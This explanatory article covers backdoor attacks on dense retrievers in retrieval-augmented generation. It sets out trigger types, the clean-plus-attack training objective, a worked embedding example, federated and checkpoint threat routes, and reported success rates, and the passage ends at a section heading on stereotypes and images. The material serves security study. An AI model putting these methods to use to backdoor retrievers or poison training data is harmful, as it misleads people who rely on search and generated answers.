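# Backdoored Retrieval Models and Malicious Federated Updates: How Queries Are Redirected over a Clean Index

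## What does it mean for a retriever to be compromised while the index is clean?

A retriever is the part of a search system that scores documents against a query and returns the best matches. Some retrievers count shared words, but many current ones use a neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine which documents count as relevant. Anyone who can change those weights can change the results without altering a document. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a manipulated retriever can redirect whole classes of queries toward hostile or irrelevant documents "even when the index is clean". The scope of that claim depends on what "clean" means, and the published attacks differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

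### From a question to an answer

Most research on tampered retrievers concerns retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a language model answers from documents that a retriever fetches. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a 2020 proposal by Facebook's AI research team. RAG appeals to organisations because they can give the system new knowledge by adding documents, without retraining the language model.

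Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents (the corpus) into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Related texts have embeddings that lie close together. The stored embeddings make up the index.

Now take a sample question from Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*: where will the 33rd Olympic Games be held? A dense retriever, meaning one that compares the embedding of the query with those of the documents, first turns the question into an embedding too. It then computes a score for each document d against the query q:

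s(q, d) = sim(f(q), g(d))

Here f is the encoder (the network that produces embeddings) for queries, and g is the encoder for documents; they may be one network or two. The function sim measures how close two embeddings are. It is usually the inner product, which multiplies the embeddings number by number and adds up the results, or the cosine similarity, which does the same after scaling both embeddings to length one. The retriever returns the k documents with the highest scores, where k is a small number such as five.

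Real embeddings hold hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the Olympic question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and the index holds three passages: one about the Paris Games at (0.6, 0.8), a general history of the Olympics at (1, 0), and an unrelated article at (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner products with the question are 0.96, 0.80 and 0, so with k = 2 the retriever returns the Paris passage and then the general history.

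Many production systems then add a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the retriever's first results. As Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, the retriever supplies a longer list of candidates, and the reranker examines the query together with each candidate and passes on only the best few. The reranker cannot recover a document that the retriever left out. Finally, the software places the remaining passages and the question in one prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

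*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles: the corpus determines what information is available, the retriever determines what the system selects, and the language model determines how the selection becomes a response. A bad selection need not produce a bad answer, since the language model may ignore an irrelevant passage or answer correctly from its training. Experiments therefore have to measure control over retrieval separately from control over the answer.

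### Backdoors, triggers and federated learning

A backdoor is behaviour trained or edited into a model that appears only on certain inputs. The trigger is the feature of the input that activates it. In a text classifier, a backdoor puts triggered texts in the wrong category. A dense retriever ranks documents rather than assigning categories, so its backdoor changes the ranking by embedding a triggered query close to unrelated documents.

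A trigger can be a single inserted word, but it can also be something that occurs in ordinary queries. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses common grammatical errors, so a user who makes one activates the backdoor without knowing it. *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) uses a topic, such as Alzheimer's disease, so any question about it activates the backdoor. The queries that share a trigger form a query class, which the attacker redirects together. The attacker wants other queries to keep returning sensible results, because users would soon abandon a retriever that failed everywhere.

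In this literature, "backdoor" can also mean an attack that changes no model. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes backdoor attacks on RAG as attacks that add malicious texts containing triggers to the knowledge database. Tran and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by timing. In a test-time backdoor, the attacker plants documents that only triggered queries will retrieve, while in a training-time backdoor, the attacker trains the trigger's effect into the weights of the retriever or the language model. A paper with "backdoor" and "RAG" in its title may therefore not involve a compromised retriever.

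Federated learning lets outsiders contribute to a model's weights. Several organisations train one model together while each keeps its own data. Each participant, or client, trains the current model locally and sends back only its update, which is the change in the weights. A server combines the updates and sends out the new model for another round. (In some versions, participants exchange updates directly, without a server.) Hospitals or banks that cannot pool their records could adapt a shared retriever this way, and Palanisamy and colleagues name both as likely users. Keeping the data local protects private records, but it also prevents the server's operator from inspecting the examples behind an update.

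### Poisoned documents and tampered weights

Corpus poisoning plants documents in the corpus without changing the retriever. *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses a typical threat model, in which the attacker can add content to the knowledge base, for instance through public websites or community-maintained pages, but has no access to the model's parameters or embedding weights. Mu and colleagues explain that the planted text must be close enough to the chosen query to enter the top k, and must then mislead the language model. Both effects depend on words that a defender can read. The planted text may be hard to find, but it is in the corpus, so a defender can check where documents came from, look for unnatural phrasing, and delete what looks wrong.

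An attack on the retriever changes the other part of the formula, the query embedding. In the three-passage example, someone could alter the query encoder so that questions containing a certain trigger are embedded at (−0.6, 0.8). For those questions, the Paris passage's score falls from 0.96 to 0.28, the general history's falls from 0.80 to −0.60, and the unrelated article's rises from 0 to 1. The article moves from last place to first, although its text and its embedding in the index are unchanged.

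Checking the documents cannot reveal the attack, because a score depends on the query, the document and the weights, and a corpus audit examines only the documents. Every file will match its trusted copy. Filters that search for strange wording will find none, because genuine authors wrote all the text.

Inspecting the index itself may not help either. Clop and Teglia train only the query encoder and keep the document encoder fixed, which they describe as standard practice, so the embeddings of existing documents should be identical before and after the tampering. If a victim instead installs a complete retriever from someone else and builds the index with it, as in *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), the embeddings may well differ from those of an untampered model. But the victim would need an untampered model to see the difference, and even then, benign retraining would change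 the embeddings too. A "clean" index is thus one whose documents have not been tampered with, even if a compromised encoder produced the embeddings.

Researchers have studied corpus poisoning far more than tampering with the retriever. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers whose main contribution is an attack. It places 42 under knowledge poisoning and five under manipulation of retrieval, but three of those five alter the query, so only two tamper with the retriever. That count is somewhat too low, because the survey files Clop and Teglia's backdoor under knowledge poisoning, although the attack works through the retriever's training, and because its search ended in April 2026, before some of the most relevant work appeared. Even so, most of what researchers know about attacks on RAG comes from experiments in which the attacker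 added content to the corpus.

### Three situations under one name

An attacker who tampers with a retriever may also change its corpus. An index is clean in the strict sense when the attacker has not added, edited or deleted any of the documents behind it, and many attacks on retrievers do not meet that condition.

An attacker may tamper with the retriever and also plant the document it is meant to return, as in Clop and Teglia's attack. Their attacker gives the victim a set of training examples and a corpus containing one malicious document. Some of the examples pair questions on the chosen topic with that document, which contains instructions for the language model, such as an order to include a harmful link. Because the retriever has been trained to rank the document highly for these questions, its text need not resemble the queries and can be written to mislead the language model. But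 a defender could still find that text in the corpus. The attacks by Long and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues also combine a backdoored retriever with planted texts. Clop and Teglia point out that Long's attack requires the victim to adopt the compromised model and the attacker to be able to write to the corpus after deployment.

An attacker does not need write access to the corpus if the attack promotes a document that is already there. In the targeted attack of Xu, Hua and Xiao, the attacker chooses an existing document and trains the retriever to return it for triggered questions, without permission to insert, edit or delete anything. They argue persuasively for studying this case, since an organisation may index published scientific papers or official technical documentation that an attacker can read but cannot alter. A false statement that appears nowhere in the corpus cannot reach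 the language model by this route, so the attacker has to find a genuine document that does harm when retrieved for the wrong question. A withdrawn guideline or one seller's product page might serve. The attacker must also know a good deal about what the corpus contains, because Xu, Hua and Xiao build their training objectives from candidate documents that the attacker already knows.

The least demanding aim is to push useful evidence out of the results, whatever takes its place. Xu, Hua and Xiao also describe an attack of this kind, which they call untargeted. Suppression works much like promotion because the ranking depends only on the differences between scores. Lowering every document's score equally would leave the ranking unchanged, so the attacker raises passages that the original retriever rated as poor matches until they fill the top k and the supporting documents drop out. The language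 model then receives authentic passages that do not answer the question.

An index stays clean in the strict sense when an attacker promotes an existing document or suppresses evidence, but not when the attacker plants a target document, even a single page among millions. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow the target passages either to be in the knowledge base already or to come from the attacker. Their successful attacks are evidence about clean indexes only where the passages were already there. The general warning from Palanisamy and colleagues does not make this distinction, and a reader who counts every backdoored retriever as support for it will overestimate how much researchers have shown.

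### Who could change the weights

Someone who supplies training data can influence a retriever without seeing the model. When the victim trains on the attacker's examples, the retriever learns the unwanted association along with the useful ones. Long and colleagues stress that their method needs no knowledge of the model's weights or the training procedure. The weak point is the assumption that the attacker can influence the victim's training data, which Liu and colleagues say an attacker often cannot control, particularly when the developers of an open model never released the original data. Clop and Teglia concede that their attack is more complex to arrange than corpus poisoning, because the victim must train on the attacker's dataset.

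The publisher of a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download and use, has far more control, because they can retrain or edit the whole model before anyone installs it. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that this danger is realistic because developers routinely use models from strangers. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, it counts more than 355 retrained variants and 67 compressed versions of one popular embedding model, bge-m3. A Korean adaptation had over 85,000 downloads. The paper adds that the safe file formats now in common use block hidden executable code but do not protect against altered weights. These figures show that attackers have an opportunity, not that anyone has distributed a backdoored retriever to real users.

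Liu and colleagues note that an intruder could reach the same position without publishing anything, either by breaking into the process that delivers model updates or by swapping the model before deployment. They also consider a shopping platform that tampers with its own retriever to favour certain products. In that case the victims are the people who search, and the organisation that would normally audit the system is the one that altered it.

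A federated client has less control over the model than a publisher does, because the server combines its update with those of other clients, though it may get to send another in each round. Palanisamy and colleagues warn that malicious clients could corrupt a shared retriever through manipulated updates, and that even subtle changes to the embeddings could alter which evidence the system retrieves. When they name federated updates as a cause of retriever manipulation, however, they cite BadRAG, which Liu and colleagues describe as an attack that constructs poisoned passages, a form of corpus poisoning. The federated route is plausible, but this citation does not demonstrate it.

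The remaining possible attacker is the operator of the federated server. The operator holds the combined weights and sends them to every client, so a dishonest operator could replace the model outright, as a checkpoint publisher could, without having to get a malicious update past the server's checks. This is an inference from the operator's role, not an experimental result on retrievers. If it is right, a safeguard that runs on the server protects clients only if they can trust the operator.

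## How can a change in the weights redirect a whole class of queries?

The attacker has to change the weights so that the embeddings of triggered queries move while those of other queries stay roughly where they were. Most published attacks do this with the same kind of training used for ordinary retrievers, and they are easiest to understand as a small addition to that training.

### Contrastive training

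A dense retriever learns from queries paired with documents that answer them. In contrastive training, each step pulls the query's embedding towards that of the relevant document (the positive) and pushes it away from those of other documents (the negatives). Some negatives are random, while others, called hard negatives, resemble the query without answering it. Long and colleagues pick their hard negatives with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

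Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a query q whose positive is d⁺, the contrastive loss is

L(q, d⁺) = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d) / τ) ]

Here s is the retriever's score, and the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The fraction is the positive's share of that sum, and the loss approaches 0 as the share approaches 1.

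The temperature τ controls how much a difference in score counts. If each embedding is drawn as an arrow of length one, the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if the query points at 20 degrees, the right document at 25 and an unrelated document at 80, the query's cosine similarity is 0.996 with the right document and 0.500 with the unrelated one. At τ = 1, the right document's share is only 62%, so training would keep pushing the query away from the unrelated document even though the ranking is already correct. At τ = 0.1, the share is 99.3%, and training can concentrate on documents whose scores are still close to the right one's. Clop and Teglia print the loss without a temperature, which is equivalent to τ = 1. Long and colleagues include one, as do Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *DEPT*, a paper on training benign retrievers.

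### The backdoor objective

To plant a backdoor, an attacker keeps the ordinary loss and adds one for triggered queries. Xu, Hua and Xiao write the combined objective as

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ L_attack(θ)

where θ stands for the weights. L_clean is the contrastive loss on ordinary pairs. L_attack is, in the simplest case, the same loss on triggered queries, with the target document as the positive. The real answer, if it is among the candidates, becomes one of the negatives. The formula contains no notion of a true or false answer, so training fits the attacker's pairs exactly as it fits the rest.

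With the attack term alone, the retriever might send every query to the target, because nothing would penalise that. The clean term adds this penalty by requiring a question without the trigger to stay near its real answer, while the attack term pulls the same question with the trigger towards the target. The two questions differ only in the trigger. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is too small, triggered queries may move only part of the way to the target, and if it is too large, ordinary searches get worse and users may notice.

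An attacker who only supplies training data cannot set λ directly, but the ratio of poisoned to ordinary pairs has the same effect. Suppose the dataset contains N ordinary pairs and n poisoned ones. Minimising the average loss over all of them is equivalent to minimising L_clean + (n/N) L_attack, where each term is averaged over its own pairs. The victim therefore introduces the backdoor by training on this dataset.

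Attackers adapt the attack term to their aims. Cheng and colleagues add a separate term for each trigger, so that one retriever can redirect several query classes to different targets. Liu and colleagues use a margin loss, which for a target t and a competing document b is

max(0, m − s(q, t) + s(q, b))

The margin loss is zero once the target leads the competitor by the margin m, so training on it stops increasing that lead. The contrastive loss never quite reaches zero, so it keeps increasing the target's lead.

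### A worked example

Suppose the attacker's target is the document at 80 degrees. Before tampering, the trigger makes no difference, and a triggered query at 20 degrees still retrieves the right document. At τ = 0.1, the target's share is 0.7%, which gives an attack loss of 4.97. Now suppose training moves triggered queries to 75 degrees.

| | Cosine with the right document (25°) | Cosine with the target (80°) |
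|---|---|---|
| Query without the trigger (20°) | 0.996 | 0.500 |
| Same query with the trigger (75°) | 0.643 | 0.996 |

The attack loss has fallen to 0.03. The query without the trigger is still at 20 degrees and no document has moved, so the clean loss has not changed.

The two documents swap ranks when the query is at 52.5 degrees, halfway between them. If training had moved the triggered query only as far as 50 degrees, the correct document would still come first, so a retriever can be partly backdoored and still return the same results. If the corpus also held a document at 76 degrees, its cosine with the triggered query would be 0.9998, and it would outrank the target. Xu, Hua and Xiao note more generally that promoting a target depends on the competing passages as well as on recognising the trigger.

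Suppressing evidence takes less precision, since any direction far from 25 degrees will do. One version of the attack in *Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022) trains a sentence-embedding model to give a triggered sentence the negative of its normal embedding, which is the farthest it can be turned. This would move the query in the drawing from 20 degrees to 200, changing the sign of every cosine and reversing the whole ranking.

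### From training examples to a class

The attacker trains the model on a sample of triggered queries, but the redirection also works on other triggered queries that users type, because the same weights process every query. If thousands of poisoned questions have only the trigger in common, the simplest weight change that lowers the loss on all of them is one that makes the model respond to the trigger.

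A simplified encoder makes this concrete. Suppose that training has taught it to add one fixed vector v to the embedding of any query that contains the trigger. With the inner product as the score,

(f(q) + v) · g(d) = f(q) · g(d) + v · g(d)

The last term does not depend on the query, so every triggered query, even one the attacker never thought of, gives the same bonus to the same documents. Real encoders are less regular than this, but Chen and colleagues' observations are compatible with the explanation. They embedded 200 ordinary sentences with the clean and the backdoored model, and the two sets of points largely overlapped. With triggered versions of the same sentences, the two models' embeddings formed separate groups.

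The trigger has to recur often enough for the network to learn it. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) describes an attack on search engines for program code that uses words already in the training data as triggers. Rare words work poorly in this attack because too few training examples contain them. Cheng and colleagues can use rare strings because they insert them into the training queries. The poisoned queries should also vary in topic. If they were all about football, the network might associate the target with football instead of the trigger.

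### What the queries in a class share

The simplest class is all queries that contain a certain word or string. Cheng and colleagues use both rare strings, which suit an attacker who types the queries or can slip text into them, and everyday phrases that other people type innocently. The more often people use an everyday phrase, the more of them the attack reaches. One common word that Xu, Hua and Xiao used occurs in 0.8% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and in 3.0% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require several facts to answer.

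Queries with grammatical errors form a looser class, since they need not share any particular word and can be on any subject. Long and colleagues took 27 types of error, including wrong articles and prepositions, from essays by learners of English. Such learners would presumably trigger the backdoor most often. Long and colleagues also note that a trigger that occurs too often would expose the attack.

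To target a topic, the attacker does not have to teach the encoder a new signal, because a working encoder already places questions about one topic near each other. The attacker redirects that region of the embedding space. Clop and Teglia chose one narrow topic, Alzheimer's disease, whose name appears in the queries, and one broad topic, nutrition, which has no defining keyword. They expected nutrition to be harder, but the backdoor worked nearly as well on it. However, a topic has no exact boundary, so a general question about dementia might fall inside or outside the Alzheimer's topic. A question about the topic also has no untriggered version for the clean term to keep unchanged.

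Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Your RAG is Unfair*, build a class from a social group, such as the members of a religion, combined with a trigger. Neither is supposed to be enough alone, so their objective needs three terms:

- The target term pulls triggered queries about the chosen group towards words that express a stereotype.
- The non-target term keeps triggered queries about other groups close to their proper documents.
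- The clean term does the same for untriggered queries about the chosen group, and also pushes them away from the stereotype words.

The encoder learns to respond to a combination. Bagwe and colleagues also plant documents once the retriever is in use, so their full attack alters the index as well.

Liu and colleagues and Dai and colleagues don't rely on a shared feature, so their class is just a list of individual queries. The attacker doesn't want the change to affect any other query. Dai and colleagues therefore also train on queries similar in meaning to the listed one, and push the planted text away from those similar queries.

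A list of queries is also harder to write into the weights than a shared trigger, because unrelated queries may require incompatible changes to the same weights. Liu and colleagues sort the listed queries into groups with few such conflicts, compute one edit per group, and remove the components of those edits that oppose each other. Their attacker has to know in advance what people will ask, unlike an attacker who uses a word or a topic.

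### One encoder or two

In the worked example, the document vectors stayed fixed. This is guaranteed when queries and documents have separate encoders and the attacker alters only the query encoder, as in the attacks by Clop and Teglia and by Bagwe and colleagues. Other retrievers, including those that Liu and colleagues attack, use one encoder for both, so a change to the weights can change the document vectors too.

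Wang and colleagues show why with the product rule. If q and d are now the embeddings themselves, and both depend on the same weights, the gradient of their score (the direction of change that raises it fastest) is

∇(q · d) = (∇q) · d + q · (∇d)

The term with ∇q raises the score by moving the query, and the term with ∇d raises it by moving the document. Wang and colleagues treat document movement as a problem because it shifts the query's target during training. An attacker can also use it to bring the query and target together. In the worked example, the query could stay at 20 degrees while the target moved from 80 degrees to about 20.

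But the target would then rank highly for every query near 20 degrees, with or without the trigger. For a class that depends on a word or a grammatical error, the attack therefore has to mostly move the query embeddings. For a single named query, moving the document's embedding makes more sense, and Dai and colleagues do this. Their objective penalises any shift in the query's embedding, so training moves the planted text's embedding instead. They reason that they can place it anywhere because the text corresponds to no natural document.

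When queries and documents share an encoder, the trigger can also move documents that contain it. In the model that Chen and colleagues attacked, any text with the trigger, whether query or document, moves to the chosen embedding. Suppose the right document, at 25 degrees, contains the trigger word and moves to 75 degrees with the triggered queries. Its cosine with an ordinary query at 20 degrees drops from 0.996 to 0.574, so people who never used the trigger may stop finding it. Its cosine with a triggered query becomes 1, which ranks it above the attacker's target. A common trigger word could move enough documents to spoil the attack.

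It is uncertain how far this happens in a real search system, because Chen and colleagues tested sentence similarity and classification, not retrieval from a corpus. Clean training pairs whose documents contain the word should keep the embeddings of some documents from shifting much. Some models also distinguish queries from documents in the input. Wang and colleagues put an instruction before each query but not before documents, so the network can treat the same word differently in each.

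Long and colleagues deliberately exploit the movement of documents, using separate encoders for queries and passages. They put grammatical errors into both the training queries and the matching passages, so that each encoder learns to associate errors with relevance. The passages they later plant also contain errors. Genuine passages with poor grammar would presumably rank higher for the same queries too, although the attacker gains nothing from that.

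### Rebuilding the index

These movements affect a search only once they reach the stored embeddings. If the attacker has altered only the query encoder, it works with the existing index immediately, and recomputing the index would change nothing.

A victim who adopts a complete new model normally rebuilds the index anyway. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the operator encodes the whole corpus with the new model, builds and checks a second index, and then switches traffic to it. For hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days of computing on specialised chips. If the new model has a backdoor, the backdoored model then produces both the query and document embeddings. Xu, Hua and Xiao re-encoded the corpus for every checkpoint in their repair experiments, so leftover embeddings cannot explain why the backdoor survived.

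Wang and colleagues warn that if operators keep the old index to save money after ordinary training of a shared encoder, the stored embeddings may no longer fit the new queries. The mismatch between unrelated models is severe. In one typical upgrade, Zhao and colleagues fitted a rotation to translate the new model's queries into the old model's space, but the search still reached only 46.8% of the new model's recall (the share of relevant documents found), a failure that ordinary users would notice.

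A light edit to a shared encoder may leave most of the old index usable. But an attack that works by moving the target document's embedding has no effect until someone encodes that document with the altered weights, because a document already in the index keeps its old embedding. The attack by Dai and colleagues can meet this condition because the attacker supplies the text, which the tampered model encodes on arrival.

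Some operators replace embeddings gradually. *RELAY* (2026), a study of image search, models this with a new query encoder that searches an index containing a growing fraction of new embeddings. During such a changeover, a backdoor in a shared encoder could be active for target documents that the system has already re-encoded and still inactive for the others.

Zhao and colleagues also examine a compromise design in which the old model selects a limited set of candidates and the new model scores only those. This would limit what a tampered new model could do, because an untampered old model would rarely select an unrelated target. But the system also searches a small index of documents it has already re-encoded, and the target could be among them.

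### A compromised reranker

A reranker reads the query and each document together, so it can catch incoherent passages that a comparison of two embeddings would miss, as Yang and colleagues explain. It uses no stored embeddings, so a tampered reranker would take effect as soon as the operator installed it, with no index to rebuild. In principle, an attacker could train one with the same objective, a clean loss plus a weighted attack loss, to score the target highly whenever the query contains the trigger. Yang and colleagues note that rerankers are often publicly available, so users could download a tampered checkpoint, just as they could with a retriever.

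The attacker would gain less from compromising a reranker than a retriever, because a reranker can only reorder the documents it receives. In the worked example, the target lies 60 degrees from the query, and in a corpus of millions an uncompromised retriever would find many closer documents and never pass the target on. A compromised reranker therefore cannot redirect a triggered query to an arbitrary document, but it can rank the least helpful of the plausible candidates first, or push the right ones below the cut-off so that they never reach the language model.

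Both the order and the cut-off have measurable effects. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tested how attacks that tamper with documents fare against untampered rerankers. Reordering the same ten candidates moved the attacked document up and increased attack success by 16.5% on average. Passing only the top five to the language model then lowered it by 4.6%, because some attacked documents fell below the cut-off. Clop and Teglia likewise found that language models followed a planted instruction less often the further down the list it appeared. An attacker who controlled the reranker could set the position directly, and one who also controlled the retriever could supply the unrelated document. Nobody seems to have published a test of a backdoored reranker, so its powers and limits are inferred here from how the pipeline works.

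## How well do backdoors planted through training data work?

Six studies have tested backdoors planted in retrievers through poisoned training examples. They report success rates from 9% to 100%, but they define success differently. Some count a query as a success if a planted document reaches the top few results, others only if the final answer, program or image is what the attacker wanted. In five of the six, the attacker also planted target documents, so the index was not strictly clean. The sixth, on image generation, tests two versions of its attack, one of which doesn't need planted documents.

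### Grammatical errors as triggers

The oldest of the six is the attack by Long and colleagues, which circulated as a preprint in 2024 and appeared in final form in 2025. They tested it on DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), a widely used retriever, with English Wikipedia split into 21 million passages as the corpus. They added grammatical errors to 20% of the training pairs but kept every question matched with a passage that answered it, so someone checking the training data would find clumsy English but no false pairs. They then added errors to 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages and put these in the corpus as the attacker's documents.

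Across five collections of questions, at least one of the 10,000 planted passages reached the top five for 9% to 52% of questions with errors. The rate was lowest on CuratedTREC and highest on SQuAD, whose questions people wrote about given Wikipedia paragraphs. For error-free questions, it was between 0.3% and 1.5%. Five passages drawn at random would include a planted one about 0.24% of the time, so the backdoor had little effect without its trigger. Ordinary retrieval also changed little. The share of error-free questions whose answer appeared in the top five moved by little more than one percentage point, and rose on three of the five collections.

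The planted passages made up only 0.048% of the corpus, but there were 10,000 of them, which is a lot to plant unnoticed in a maintained collection. The percentage alone does not determine the result. When Long and colleagues shrank the corpus to 210,000 passages and planted 100, keeping the percentage the same, top-five success on WebQuestions fell from 12.5% to 6.6%.

Part of the effect exists without a backdoor. In a second test, on the dense retriever Contriever, the untampered model returned a planted passage in its top 25 for 8.9% of the questions with errors, perhaps because shared errors make two texts slightly alike. The backdoored model did so for 35.5%. The loss in retrieval quality was easier to see in this test, as the share of relevant passages found in the first 100 results dropped from 81.5% to 76.9%.

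The attack's success depends heavily on the type of grammatical error. When the researchers tested one type at a time, wrong verb forms and badly chosen near-synonyms each gave a top-five success rate of about 20%, while wrong prepositions gave only 2%. Having ChatGPT paraphrase the questions reduced success from 6.6% to 0.1%, because the paraphrases corrected the grammar. The researchers doubt that developers would rewrite every query unless they already suspected this attack, and they note that a paraphrase can change what the user meant.

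### Why hard negatives make the backdoor stronger

Hard negatives, which are wrong passages that resemble the query, normally make a retriever more accurate, but Long and colleagues found that they also make it easier to backdoor. They compared hard negatives with batch negatives. Training handles queries in groups called batches, and batch negatives are the passages that belong to the other queries in the batch, used as wrong answers. They take almost no extra work to obtain. The figures below are for the top five results on WebQuestions.

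| Negatives for each training query | Right answer found, error-free questions | Planted passage returned, error-free questions | Planted passage returned, questions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 51.1% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 127 from the batch, 128 hard | 59.7% | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| 63 from the batch, 64 hard | 60.9% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| 63 from the batch without poisoned passages, 64 hard | 58.0% | 7.2% | 50.1% |
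| 128 hard | 60.2% | 14.5% | 59.9% |

With 20% of the pairs poisoned, about 25 of 127 batch negatives contain grammatical errors, and the contrastive loss penalises the model for matching these wrong passages to a query with errors. Hard negatives, by contrast, come from a keyword search over passages that are nearly all error-free. A poisoned query then has only one candidate with errors, the right one, so the model can learn to use errors to identify it. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the poisoned passages from the batch negatives, and success with the half-and-half mixture rose from 10% to 50%.

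Removing clean negatives from a batch with no hard negatives, however, raised success only from 3.5% to 8.4%, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The way the loss is calculated suggests the rest. Suppose a query with errors has one positive and four negatives, and the temperature is 1. If the negatives are so hard that all five passages have the same score, the positive's share is 20% and the loss is 1.61. Suppose the model then adds 2 to the score of any passage with errors whenever the query has errors. If only the positive has errors, its share rises to 65% and the loss falls to 0.43. If one negative has them too, the positive's share rises only to 42%.

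The grammar clue helps little when the negatives are easy. If the positive already leads them by 5, its share is 97% and its loss is 0.03, so the clue can lower the loss by at most 0.03. Learning grammar as a shortcut lowers the loss substantially only when the other passages are both hard to tell from the answer and free of errors.

An operator who gave up hard negatives to be safe would lose about nine points of accuracy. Mixing them with some ordinary batch negatives looks better, since the third row of the table has the highest accuracy and a fairly low attack success rate. An attacker would not want hard negatives alone either, because planted passages would then appear for one in seven error-free questions, and somebody would probably notice.

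### One document for a whole topic

The retriever in that attack learns to favour any passage that contains errors. The attacker can write the passages later, but none is guaranteed to appear in the results. Clop and Teglia, also in 2024, instead tied a whole topic to one planted document.

The backdoor was tested on NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 medical documents, and on HotpotQA, which has more than five million documents on all subjects. The planted document came first for 99% to 100% of the questions about Alzheimer's disease and for 97% to 98% of those about nutrition. Both collections already held genuine documents on these topics, which the planted document had to outrank.

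A second experiment by Clop and Teglia helps show how much the tampering adds. They left the retriever alone and planted a small set of documents that ChatGPT had written to match the topic. For Alzheimer's disease, at least one of these documents ranked in the top five for 86% of questions on NFCorpus and 61% on HotpotQA. For nutrition, the figure was 25% on both. Corpus poisoning was a reasonable substitute for the backdoor on a narrow topic with an obvious keyword, but a poor one on a broad topic, where the backdoor remained almost as effective.

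On NFCorpus, training on poisoned data improved ordinary retrieval as much as training on honest data did. Both raised the share of relevant documents among the first five from 33% to 40%, so a developer who watched this number would see the gain they had hoped for. Clop and Teglia tested only one embedding model and don't state what share of the training pairs they poisoned, so it remains unclear how little poison would be enough.

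For the attack to work, the language model then had to follow the planted document's instructions. In the full pipeline, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did so for 91% to 100% of the questions. Vicuna-7B did so less often. For Alzheimer's questions on NFCorpus, its rate fell from 75% with three retrieved documents to 17% with ten, even though the planted document was still at the top. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and their behaviour is a poor guide to that of current models. The retrieval figures are less dated, because no language model takes part in the ranking.

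### Measuring the answer instead of the ranking

In TrojanRAG, a 2024 attack by Cheng and colleagues, the attacker trains and publishes the retriever and plants texts that support false answers. In the main results, a system using the language model Vicuna gave exactly the attacker's answer to 75% to 90% of triggered questions on four question-answering datasets when the triggers were rare strings, and to 61% to 90% when they were everyday phrases. Without an attack, the range was 4% to 7%. Cheng and colleagues report that the retriever worked as well as a clean one on normal queries.

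It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the backdoor. A language model wrote the planted texts to fit particular questions, so an untampered retriever might well return some of them too. Comparing the tampered retriever with an untampered one, as Clop and Teglia did with theirs, would help isolate the backdoor's effect.

### Insecure code

The later studies apply the same methods to other kinds of output. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines programming assistants that fetch existing code as an example for a language model to follow. The attacker publishes a backdoored retriever and gets ten insecure snippets into the victim's collection of about 22,000. The trigger is one of three common words in programmers' requests, each found in 6% to 8% of the test queries. The retriever has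 learned to connect that word with a certain name in the code, which the planted snippets contain.

In the main results, at least one planted snippet reached the top five for 37% to 51% of the triggered queries, and the top position for 11% to 18%. In the same test, the older attack from *Backdooring Neural Code Search* reached the top five for 0.2% to 2.3%. In the results, the headline figure of 51.29% belongs to an attacker who cannot read the victim's whole collection, although the introduction attributes it to one who can. The best figure with full access was 50.04%, and for two of the three words the attacker did better without that access.

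A retriever trained to favour a feature of the text, such as a name in the code, seems to need several planted items. For one of the trigger words, a single snippet reached the top five for only 12% of queries, and a hundred snippets raised this to 80% or slightly more. Clop and Teglia achieved almost complete success with one document because their training pairs named that document, but this means the attacker must choose it before the victim trains the retriever.

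Ordinary code search again appeared to improve. On queries without the trigger word, the clean retriever had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.614, while the backdoored ones had 0.657 to 0.669. This measure is the average of a score given to each query, which is 1 if the right snippet comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Li and colleagues suggest that the poisoned training made the retriever distinguish more sharply between queries with and without the trigger word. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the higher scores.

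The figures for insecure output need more caution. GPT-4o produced vulnerable code for 29% to 41% of the triggered queries, against 18% in a system without an attack. Under the older attack, it still produced vulnerable code for 21% to 26%, although the planted snippets were among the ten results it was shown for at most 4% of queries. The new backdoor added between 5 and 21 percentage points over the older attack. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. On 100 samples that human reviewers also examined, it wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe ones, which could account for much of the background rate.

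These results all come from tests on one programming language, Python, and one retriever, CodeBERT. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other models or datasets may give different results.

### Stereotypes and images

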